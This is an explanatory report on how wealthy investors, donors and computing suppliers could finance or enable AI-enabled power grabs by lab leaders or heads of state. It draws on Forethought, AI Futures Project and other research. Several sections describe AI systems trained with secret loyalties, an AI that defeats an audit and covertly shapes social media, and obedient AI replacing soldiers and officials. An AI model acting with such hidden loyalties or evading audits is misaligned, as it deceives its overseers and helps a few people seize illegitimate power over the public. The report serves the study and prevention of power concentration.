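# Wealthy outsiders as financiers and allies in AI-enabled power grabs

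## Outside patrons and what a power grab requires

An AI-enabled power grab is an attempt by a few people to use advanced AI to gain control of a state or another dominant institution without legitimate authority or accountability. Its leaders could plausibly be people who run a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) or senior political officeholders who can use a lab's models. Either may lack something the attempt needs, which rich people and firms outside the lab and the government might supply. These outsiders could pay for the attempt, win political support for it, or provide essential resources such as data centres or a social network.

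An *insider* is a person with authority or working access inside a lab, such as its chief executive, a director, or a senior researcher who can change how a model behaves. An *outside patron* is a wealthy person or firm that supports a lab's insiders, or a political leader, without leading the attempt to gain power. A billionaire who takes over the lab and starts giving the orders is no longer a patron. A patron need not know what the support is for.

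Whether someone is an "outsider" depends on which lab is being discussed. Google owns DeepMind, yet Google and Amazon have both been big backers of Anthropic "despite their own AI efforts" (Axios, *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*, 2026). Elon Musk is an insider at xAI, a supplier to Anthropic and an outsider to OpenAI. His rocket company SpaceX owns the frontier lab xAI and the social platform X, and has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to supply Anthropic with computing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

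Whether an outsider is supporting a power grab depends largely on whether the power is legitimate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, offers three tests: whether the person gained power by methods widely recognised as fair, such as winning elections or building better products, rather than by fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits; whether courts, voters and the press can still check that power; and whether it was gained openly. Buying shares in a lab, funding a candidate, lobbying for a bill and suing a rival normally pass, and the document notes that people often seek advantage legitimately in ordinary life. This report cites real investors, donors and litigants as evidence of which forms of influence exist and how much effect they have, not to suggest that they are attempting a power grab.

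### Three forms of power grab

The armed coup is the most familiar kind of power grab. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* defines coups as illegal attempts by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive, and finds that they have become much rarer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the researcher Tom Davidson counted more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, few of them in mature democracies. He worries that armies will come to rely on AI systems, which would obey whoever controls them. A group with a large technical lead might even build its own weapons without using the existing army.

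An elected leader can also dismantle the checks on their own power. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the steady centralisation of power and undercutting of checks and balances. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law along the way. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office. By 2020, most observers considered it an authoritarian state. The change was too gradual to date to a particular day, and many of the steps were legal.

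In the remaining form, the public bodies stay in place and private parties make their decisions for them. This closely resembles *state capture*, a concept from the study of corruption. *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* defined it as firms shaping a state's laws and policies to their own advantage by illicit means. The term has since acquired a broader meaning, which Ismail (2025) gives as close collusion between the state, usually its executive branch, and a narrow group, usually of wealthy businesspeople.

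80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* imagines a company, Apex AI, that gets three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing all American AI development, and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Six years after Apex's first breakthrough, AI systems belonging to Apex and one other firm draft most of the proposals and assess the options, though the council still formally makes every decision. Private firms already have a milder form of this influence, since they decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out. But a firm making decisions about its own product hasn't seized power, because a power grab requires someone to take control of a public decision through deceit or pressure.

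### What an attempt needs

A dictator can't personally collect the taxes and hold the guns, so power grabs have always needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to go along. Their refusal has been a check on would-be rulers.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how plotters get round that check. On Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore need to make everyone in the army expect that everyone else will accept the coup. They capture the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and count on soldiers to take the lack of objection as acceptance. A tenth of the army might be enough if the rest can't find out what their colleagues think. The rest of society still has to cooperate afterwards. Davidson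 mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

AI could shorten the list of people whose help an attempt needs, by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. How far it could do so is the main point on which views of outside patrons divide, and a report on AI-enabled coups that Davidson co-wrote for the research group Forethought takes the possibility very seriously. With today's institutions, the requirements look roughly like this:

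| An attempt needs | Lab insiders | A head of state | What an outside patron could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable model, and access to it | Have both by default | Must buy, order or seize access | Little, unless the patron owns another lab |
| Computing capacity | Often rent it | Has some, and may be able to requisition more | Chips, data centres, electricity |
| Money | Have revenue, but keep raising capital | Has a budget, within limits that the legislature sets | Investment, loans, election spending |
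| Legal cover | Have little of their own | Has formal powers and can claim lawful authority | Lawyers, friendly legislators |
| Officials who go along | Have contacts and contracts | Appoints and dismisses many of them | Political connections |
| Public acceptance | Reach people through their products | Has an electoral mandate and a platform | Newspapers, broadcasters, social platforms |
| Force | Have none | Commands the army and police, who may refuse unlawful orders | Very little; perhaps drones or satellite links |

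Lab insiders are strong in the top row of the table and weak towards the bottom, and a head of state is close to the reverse. Davidson draws the same contrast, noting that a company has exclusive access to its newest models by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in their development to get it. But a president can order AI systems that obey the president and argue in public that this is lawful. The company would have to act in secret, by training a *secret loyalty* (a concealed disposition to serve one person or group) into its models, and someone might discover it years later with a better test. A patron's usefulness therefore depends on whom the patron is helping. A lab's leader would most want political cover, and a president might want a way into a lab.

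Of the resources a power grab requires, computing power is the one that outsiders most visibly hold. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at that time. DeepMind and Meta's lab, by contrast, use machines that their parent companies own.

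### Financier, political ally, asset owner

A patron can help in three ways, and they leave the patron with different kinds of hold over the person helped.

A **financier** supplies money, usually in return for a share of future profits or a promise of repayment. Once the lab has spent the money, the financier's main threat is to withhold the next instalment.

A **political ally** supplies influence through endorsements, introductions to officials and campaign money. In the United States, much of that money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Politicians have no contractual obligation to return the favour.

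The **owner of a complementary asset** has something that an AI model needs to have its effect and that the lab doesn't own. MIT Sloan traces the idea to the economist David Teece's work in the 1980s. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply it to AI in *Old Moats for New Models*, describing specialised infrastructure and capabilities to which established firms "can ration access". The ability to ration access sets this role apart. A data centre's owner can supply or refuse access month after month, which gives the owner *bargaining power*, the share of the gains that a party can obtain because the others would lose something if it withdrew.

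One firm can be both an investor and a supplier. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on computing from Amazon.

### Shares, votes and boards

Whether a financier has any say in a lab depends on their *control rights*, which are legal or contractual powers to decide, veto, appoint or withhold. An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on the company's profits. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. However, a company can hand out control rights and claims on profits in different proportions.

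At SpaceX, shareholders other than Musk carry much of the financial risk but can't change who is in charge. The shares sold to the public carry one vote each and Musk's carry ten, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's class of shares also elects a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed with the US regulator. In a letter described by Fortune, investors who objected to the plan estimated that it would give Musk 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The filing put his share of the votes at 85.1%. Only Musk's own class can vote to remove him.

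A *non-voting share* carries a claim on profits but no vote on general company matters. A *convertible note* is a loan that can turn into shares later, on terms agreed in advance. Until it converts, the holder is a creditor with a right to repayment and any other protections in the contract, but no shareholder's vote. Google has used both at Anthropic, where its 14% stake came with no votes and no board seat, according to court filings summarised by Data Center Dynamics.

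Two further structures limit what even voting shareholders can demand. One is the *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, which gives them a lawful reason to turn down the most profitable option. The other is *control by a nonprofit*, which typically has the power to appoint the company's directors. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, investors can put billions into the company and still have no vote on who sits on the nonprofit's board.

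### An invented case

Suppose a lab called Tern is short of cash, and its chief executive now believes that Tern would run the country better than the government does. Ines Brandt, who made a fortune in freight, does not work at Tern.

Brandt starts as a financier. She lends Tern $5 billion on a convertible note and later buys non-voting shares, and the money pays for a model that Tern could not otherwise have trained. She can refuse to invest again, but that threat is much weaker once Tern's customers cover its costs and it no longer needs investors.

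Next she becomes a political ally, spending $200 million through a super PAC on candidates who favour Tern. One of them wins the presidency. Friends of Tern get posts in the defence ministry, which adopts Tern's models without an outside audit. If the president disappoints her, Brandt can fund an opponent at the next election, but that election might not be held.

She also owns a television network and the data centres that run half of Tern's models. Her hold is strongest here because she can switch these off. It weakens if Tern builds its own data centres, and disappears if the government takes hers. That would be *expropriation*, in which whoever controls the means of enforcement takes property or claims without adequate compensation.

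Every step so far has ordinary, lawful counterparts. The power grab begins when Tern's chief executive has a secret loyalty trained into the ministry's models and uses them to stop officials from carrying out a court order. Brandt may have planned this with the chief executive, half suspected it, or known nothing about it. Her money and machines helped just as much whichever is true, but a prosecutor's case against her would be very different.

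### What evidence exists

Nobody has yet used AI to seize a state, with or without a rich backer, so the only evidence is about parts of the process. Contracts and securities filings show which rights investors and suppliers hold, but not whether they would risk using them. Court records are better evidence of that because they show boards, founders and investors in open conflict, though over control of companies rather than countries. Election records show who spent what, but are much weaker evidence of what the spending changed, since a winning candidate might have won without it.

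The only evidence on how patrons fared after the leader they backed took office comes from past seizures of power. Those leaders still depended on large numbers of human soldiers, officials and workers. If AI removes that dependence, the precedents may be misleading, and only theory is available for that situation.

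## The view that lab leaders will need few allies

An outside patron matters to a would-be ruler only while the ruler needs something the patron has. Some researchers expect advanced AI to remove most of those needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest statement of this view. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they don't list investors, donors or media owners.

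Their argument is about AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and it could control robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers. They estimate that if AI is as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies, each working almost five times as many hours a year as a person. A plotter with that workforce would have much less reason to ask anyone for help.

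### Why rulers have needed other people

Coup plotters have needed soldiers to go along with them at the moment of seizure. Naunihal Singh calls this a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted from his book in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven in Ghana.

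Singh therefore rejects the idea that the stronger or more popular side simply wins. If he is right, a patron who owns a broadcaster could help plotters more than one who offers to pay the soldiers.

Selectorate theory is about how leaders stay in power once they have it. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) distinguishes two groups within a country's population. The *selectorate* is the people who have a real say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader can't do without. In a democracy the winning coalition is roughly a majority of voters, while in a junta it may be a handful of generals and colonels.

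A leader keeps the coalition loyal with public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, which go only to its members. Each member must get at least as much as they could expect from defecting to a rival. The rival can promise a great deal, but members discount the promise because they can't be sure of a lasting place in the rival's coalition.

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives a simplified model of what this loyalty costs. If the leader uses only private rewards, the total cost is (W/S) × R, where W is the size of the winning coalition, S is the size of the selectorate and R is the government's budget.

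Take a government with $100 billion to spend, a selectorate of one million people, and a ruler who needs 200,000 of them. A rival could offer 200,000 people $500,000 each. But any one person has only a one-in-five chance of being among them, so the offer is worth $100,000. The ruler can match it by paying $100,000 to each of 200,000 supporters, at a cost of $20 billion. Now suppose that machines do most of the supporters' work and the ruler needs only 1,000 people:

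| People the ruler needs | People who could fill those places | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $20 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $50 million | $50 billion |

With a million people still eligible, the cost of loyalty falls by a factor of 200, and the ruler keeps the difference. The bottom row shows an exception: if the people the ruler still needs are hard to replace, each can demand a fortune. This matters for patrons because the owners of the largest data centres are harder to replace than soldiers. AI therefore weakens allies in general, but it might strengthen the few who own something scarce, at least until the ruler can seize it or build a substitute.

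A government's source of income also affects how it treats its citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with income that requires little work from their citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian. Governments without such income were more likely to increase public goods and democratise. Forethought suggests that AI could have a similar effect to oil. A government that relies on taxes from a few AI companies would have less financial reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

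### How AI could take their place

The most direct way to avoid relying on reluctant soldiers and officials is to replace them with AI systems that obey one person or a small group. Forethought calls this obedience *singular loyalty*. A head of state, who is often the formal commander of the armed forces, could demand it openly.

Forethought imagines an army that buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. In some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. They also wouldn't wait to see what others did, so the plotter would no longer face the coordination problem that Singh describes.

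A lab's chief executive has no authority over an army and would have to rely on secret loyalties instead. Forethought worries that a chief executive who had already replaced the lab's staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, without any engineer having to join the plot or keep quiet about it. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to military systems.

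Davidson told AXRP that, as with human soldiers, a loyal tenth of the machines could be enough to seize power if the others were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

But Davidson also thinks this route might be technically impossible. He expects an army to spread control of its weapons across hundreds of specialised systems rather than hand it all to one general-purpose model. Contractors and security staff would check the designs for this sort of tampering. It is very hard to predict whether one lab's AI could keep hidden control over all these systems.

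Plotters also need strategists, lawyers, hackers and weapons designers, any of whom might expose the plot. *Exclusive access* to the most capable AI would let a few people do without them. Forethought expects labs to withhold their most dangerous models from the public, while chief executives might demand to use them unmonitored, citing productivity. Many researchers currently need access to do their jobs, but a lab could revoke it once AI can do AI research.

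The people who kept access could use the AI to plan a political campaign, find gaps in a constitution or design weapons in secret. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all simultaneously that a coup had already won broad support. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio station, so the plotters wouldn't need a friendly media owner.

Forethought accepts that a coup leader might start with human supporters, but the leader could later replace all of them with AI, "including their closest allies". Strikes would also be much less effective, because machines could do the strikers' work. In the selectorate formula, the size of the winning coalition (W) would fall to zero, and so would the cost of loyalty. A patron who had paid for the coup would then have little to rely on except the ruler's promises.

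### A chief executive takes over quietly

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* illustrates this view with a story in which outsiders play very little part. In July 2027 the chief executive of OpenBrain, a fictional company with a large lead over its rivals, fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has private use of an AI that never refuses a request, and he orders it to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him. A few compliant employees give him the access he lacks, believing that he is investigating insider threats. By the end of August he has almost won, without help from investors, donors or politicians.

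Outsiders appear later, mostly as people the AI manipulates or pushes aside. Together with its AI, OpenBrain lobbies the government to merge all American AI development, and the president gives the company its rivals' computing capacity. The rivals' chief executives suspect the AI of a hidden loyalty and insist on an audit, which it defeats. Social media companies let the AI run their algorithms or write the code for them, and it quietly promotes flattering stories about its master. In the 2028 election, a former official with close ties to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. From that post, he gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people until he is making the real decisions.

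He ends up with computing capacity, good publicity and a friendly president. A patron might have supplied all of these, but he gets them mainly through his AI. The AI Futures Project also considers a version with several conspirators. More people inside the company would make the sabotage easier and leave fewer potential whistleblowers, though powerful AI "may largely obviate the need for human allies".

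The story depends on two large assumptions, that developers have learned to give AI the goals they intend and that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. The AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions don't fit together well. If the chief executive can't check the AI's goals either, he can't be sure that it is loyal to him rather than using him.

Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". These are informed guesses, and neither measures how much a patron would change the odds.

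### Getting to that point

When the story begins, OpenBrain already has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI programmers, and whatever its investors and suppliers did to make that possible has already happened. The main weakness of the argument that patrons will matter little is that it assumes the plotter already has very capable AI at their disposal. Patrons could matter a great deal in getting to that point.

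Forethought's own scenarios include many points at which wealthy outsiders could help. AI with singular or secret loyalties is dangerous only once governments and armies have adopted it, and people have to decide to do that. In one scenario, a president fills the government with loyal AI despite media outcry and resignations, because the president is popular and the courts allow it. Donors and media owners could help make a president popular. In another, a company "raises trillions of dollars in revenues and investments" before its chief executive orders robots to build an army of drones. At least some of that money would come from outsiders.

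Forethought also recommends spreading decision-making through *vertical disintegration*, which means having separate companies own different stages of AI production. That would achieve little if suppliers had no power over a lab.

A defender of the view could answer that AI will soon do the political work too. Forethought expects that a leader with exclusive access to AI would use it to win elections and form alliances. But in his 2025 interview, Davidson expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding and mathematics, because a computer can check a proof or a program automatically but can't easily check a political plan. If so, a lab's leader might be able to do without human researchers but still need human politicians.

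Some of the necessary technology already exists. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, reports that researchers can train secret loyalties into models anyone can download, and that auditors miss these loyalties if they can only question the model. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this is far less serious than helping someone seize a country.

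*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a May 2026 essay, sets out three conditions for a secretly loyal model to do serious harm. The model must serve the intended person reliably, hide its loyalty, and be capable and widely used enough. The author thought that models already met the reliability condition or nearly did. Concealment was the least certain condition, since developers can monitor much of a model's reasoning and communication. The author expected models to become capable enough once AI could do AI research by itself, which every frontier lab was trying to achieve.

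By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading labs' research, but it had not replaced their researchers, and no country had replaced its army with robots. The conditions that would let a lab's leader do without allies are therefore only partly in place. The rest could arrive quickly, which would leave less time in which a patron's help would be useful.

Competition between labs is another obstacle to acting alone. According to the essay, a person who corrupts one lab's models probably hasn't corrupted the others', so a government could have models from several labs check one another's work. That safeguard fails if one company gets far ahead, which the author thinks is more likely than not because AI progress will accelerate. The rising cost of developing frontier AI is another reason to expect fewer competitors, according to Forethought, but labs still depend on outside investors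 to help pay that cost.

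## The view that financiers and allies decide who can seize power

A lab's leader can use AI to replace allies only after someone has paid for the AI. On this view, the people who supply the money and computing hardware choose which labs reach the frontier, and they can attach conditions to their help. A plotter they turned away would never have AI capable enough to replace them.

### What frontier AI costs

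Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. In November it went public and also sold shares privately to seven technology companies. The gross proceeds were $119.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). It has now raised around $259 billion before fees.

It has promised to spend far more than that. Its amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur about half the total by the end of 2030. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts only signed contracts for computing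 power and gives smaller figures of $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI.

OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its finances are harder to determine. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). By 12 November it had raised another $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), bringing the year's total to at least $125 billion. OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in a July presentation to investors, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

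SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), though some of that will pay for rockets and satellites. SpaceX also had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and had just borrowed $20 billion to pay off older loans to X and xAI. It builds many of its own data centres, so it has no total comparable to the other two companies' contracts, but AI took $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, but its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which makes xAI less dependent on outsiders.

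Most labs don't have such an owner. A lab that can't raise money on this scale drops out of the race, and its leaders lose their chance of using frontier AI to seize power. Financiers as a group therefore help decide who the contenders are. The supply of computing power is also concentrated. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than half of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts that AIStockWire counts.

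### Turning money into labour

Money may also buy much more once AI is advanced. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, made this argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Today, a billionaire who wants a huge amount of work done has to find skilled people willing to do it. Organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and it takes a long time to raise and educate more workers. If AI could do any job, the billionaire could pay for more computing capacity and run more copies of the AI. They could use that labour to gain wealth and power, and spend the proceeds on more labour. Hadshar accepts that a shortage of computing capacity would slow this loop, but she still expects it to run much faster than anything today. Most people would lose the bargaining power that their labour now gives them.

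Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the most generous handouts. A small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy, decides what to invest in and shapes what people believe. She expects them to gain this power mostly by making deals and turning the public against their opponents, and less by using robot armies.

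This forecast is about much more capable AI. Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

Hadshar's argument is stronger evidence that wealth in general will matter than that outsiders' wealth will. The most powerful actors in her account are AI companies, firms in the chip supply chain and the governments that host them. A billionaire without a lab would have to rent AI workers from one, and the lab could refuse, raise the price or monitor what the workers did. The lab's leader could turn the company's revenue into labour without asking anyone. The outsiders who gain most from Hadshar's loop are those who own computing capacity, because every extra copy of an AI worker needs it to run.

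In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how economic concentration could turn into political power. In his scenario, governments badly want growth and fear losing to rival countries, so they give AI companies their own, looser legal regime, which helps those companies buy up other businesses. An "AI black hole" then swallows much of the economy, including energy and logistics. The resulting giants become partners of the security services and could punish a country or a company by cutting off its access to AI.

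Carvalho also expects democratic institutions to break down. Once elites no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have an incentive to undo public education and other egalitarian reforms.

He calls this a tail risk. The concentration part of the argument also depends on frontier AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. The labs' spending commitments suggest that it is still expensive. But Carvalho's scenario isn't obviously good for outside patrons. If AI companies absorb the energy and logistics industries, the former owners will have sold the assets that made them useful allies.

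### Why an inventor may have to share

David Teece's theory of complementary assets gives a more precise reason to think that outsiders could have leverage. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), he asked why inventors often earn less from their inventions than other firms do. One of his examples is EMI, the British music and electronics company that developed the CT scanner. Hospitals needed training and maintenance along with the machine, and EMI was poorly placed to provide them, unlike General Electric, which brought out its own scanner. EMI left the business within about eight years of launching its scanner in the United States.

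Teece's explanation has two parts. An inventor does badly if rivals can easily copy the invention, and also if it needs complementary assets that the inventor can't readily obtain. Teece distinguishes three types of asset:

- **Generic** assets are useful for many purposes, so an inventor can get them from many suppliers on ordinary terms.
- **Specialised** assets involve dependence in one direction. Either the invention depends on the asset or the asset depends on the invention.
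- **Cospecialised** assets and inventions depend on each other, so each owner can hurt the other by walking away.

Money is a generic asset, since one investor's dollar buys the same chips as another's. Data centres are more specialised, because a lab has to adapt its software to particular chips and can't replace a very large supplier quickly. But suppliers often depend on the labs too. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the contract value that AIStockWire tracks, and Oracle's share, roughly $300 billion, comes entirely from OpenAI. Oracle could badly harm OpenAI by switching off its machines, but it would lose almost all of this business.

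### Putting a number on leverage

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way of dividing the gains from a joint project according to what each participant adds. If participants join one at a time, each adds some value to the group already there. A participant's share, called their Shapley value, is the average of what they add over all possible orders of joining.

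Suppose Tern, the invented lab, has a project that would earn $6 billion. Only the chief executive can run it, and it can't start without outside money. If Ines Brandt, Tern's financier, is the only person who can provide that money, whichever of the two arrives second completes the deal and receives the full $6 billion. Each comes second half the time, so each has a Shapley value of $3 billion, or half the total.

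Now add Cole, another rich financier. He might be an alternative to Brandt, offering the same money. Or the project might need both of them, perhaps because Brandt has the cash and Cole has the data centres. There are six possible orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the deal if either financier will do | Who completes the deal if Tern needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, Brandt, Cole | Brandt | Cole |
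| Chief executive, Cole, Brandt | Cole | Brandt |
| Brandt, chief executive, Cole | Chief executive | Cole |
| Brandt, Cole, chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Cole, chief executive, Brandt | Chief executive | Brandt |
| Cole, Brandt, chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive |

If either financier alone is enough, the chief executive completes the deal in four of the six orders and gets two-thirds, or $4 billion. Brandt and Cole get one-sixth each, or $1 billion. If Tern needs both, each of the three completes the deal in two of the orders and gets one-third, or $2 billion. If Tern can pay for the project out of its own revenue, the chief executive gets all $6 billion.

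Brandt is equally rich in every version, but her share ranges from half to nothing depending on whether Tern can get what she offers from somebody else. A patron gains leverage by offering something scarce, so wealth helps only if it can buy that.

Each additional rival weakens a financier further. With *n* interchangeable financiers, the chief executive completes the deal unless he or she arrives first, which happens in one of every *n* + 1 orders. The chief executive therefore gets *n*/(*n* + 1), and each financier gets 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With seven financiers, each gets 1/56, or less than 2%.

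The Shapley value is a benchmark, and real bargaining could give a patron more or less. If Brandt asks for $1 billion, Cole can offer to accept half of that, and they could keep undercutting each other until the chief executive keeps almost everything. If they agree to negotiate as one, the two-person case applies again, and they get $3 billion between them instead of $2 billion. If two interchangeable labs are competing for the only available financier, the Shapley value gives the financier two-thirds.

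Political allies fit the same pattern. A lab's leader can look for support from many donors, but a country has only one president at a time. The president's help is much harder to replace, so the president can ask for more in return.

### Backers have been competing to get in

By this standard, investors in the leading labs have been in a weak position. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The next day it set the price at $83 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and it ended up selling 1.127 billion shares, including a small number from existing shareholders. The seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid the same $83 for non-voting shares. Any one of these investors would have found it very hard to stop Anthropic by declining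 to invest.

Anthropic also didn't urgently need new funding. Mowshowitz notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. For its day-to-day costs, it was close to the version of the example in which the insider can pay alone.

OpenAI's backers probably have more leverage than Anthropic's. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Its July presentation projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash. Three companies provided the $110 billion it announced in February, and few others could invest that much. Even so, one of the three was Amazon, which also backs Anthropic. A company that invests in competing labs seems more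 concerned with not missing out than with choosing which lab wins.

Computing capacity has been harder to get than money. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the market for it "intensely competitive" and warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If the other suppliers have no spare capacity, a lab can't play them off against one another. It needs all of them, as in the case where Tern needs both Brandt and Cole.

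Anthropic has been working to depend less on any single supplier. It spent years building software that moves its work between four families of chips, which makes each supplier easier to replace. Between May and October 2026 it signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, even though SpaceX owns a rival lab. It has also begun to set up its own data centres, with partners providing the sites and power. SpaceX had a financial reason to sell, since leasing computing capacity helped nearly triple its AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

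These are the conditions of a boom, and they could change quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it has to reserve capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, and that reserving too much could leave it unable to pay. If revenue fell well short, a lab could owe hundreds of billions of dollars when most investors had become too wary to invest. A patron who was still willing to lend could then demand a great deal in return.

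Many people with capital want to invest in a profitable business. Far fewer would knowingly pay for a power grab, so a patron willing to do so might have considerable leverage over the plotter. But a lab's leader doesn't need such a patron. They can raise the money for data centres on ordinary terms and keep the plan secret, and investors who don't know about the plan can't bargain for a share of the power.

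## The view that wide outside ownership restrains lab leaders

On this view, the danger is a lab with too few outside owners, because outside investors may be in a position to find out about a leader's plan to seize power and object to it. Shareholders in a listed company receive audited accounts, vote on directors and can take the company to court. If a lab has many shareholders, with different interests and in different countries, a chief executive who wanted to seize power would have to deceive or win over many people who stood to lose from it.

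*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the main statement of the case for wide ownership. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Bostrom wants to prevent power grabs, but also to share the profits more widely and give rival countries less reason to race.

### Bostrom's proposal

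Companies would develop AGI, and people all over the world could buy shares in them. The proposal has five elements:

1. Wide international shareholding. Savers, pension funds, charities and governments can all invest, including the governments of rival countries.
2. Protection from expropriation. The host government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.
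3. Stronger corporate governance. The board might meet more often than usual and have its own resources for overseeing the company.
4. A government framework for responsible AI. The host government can block unsafe products, and can halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards.
5. International agreements, as far as countries find them desirable and feasible.

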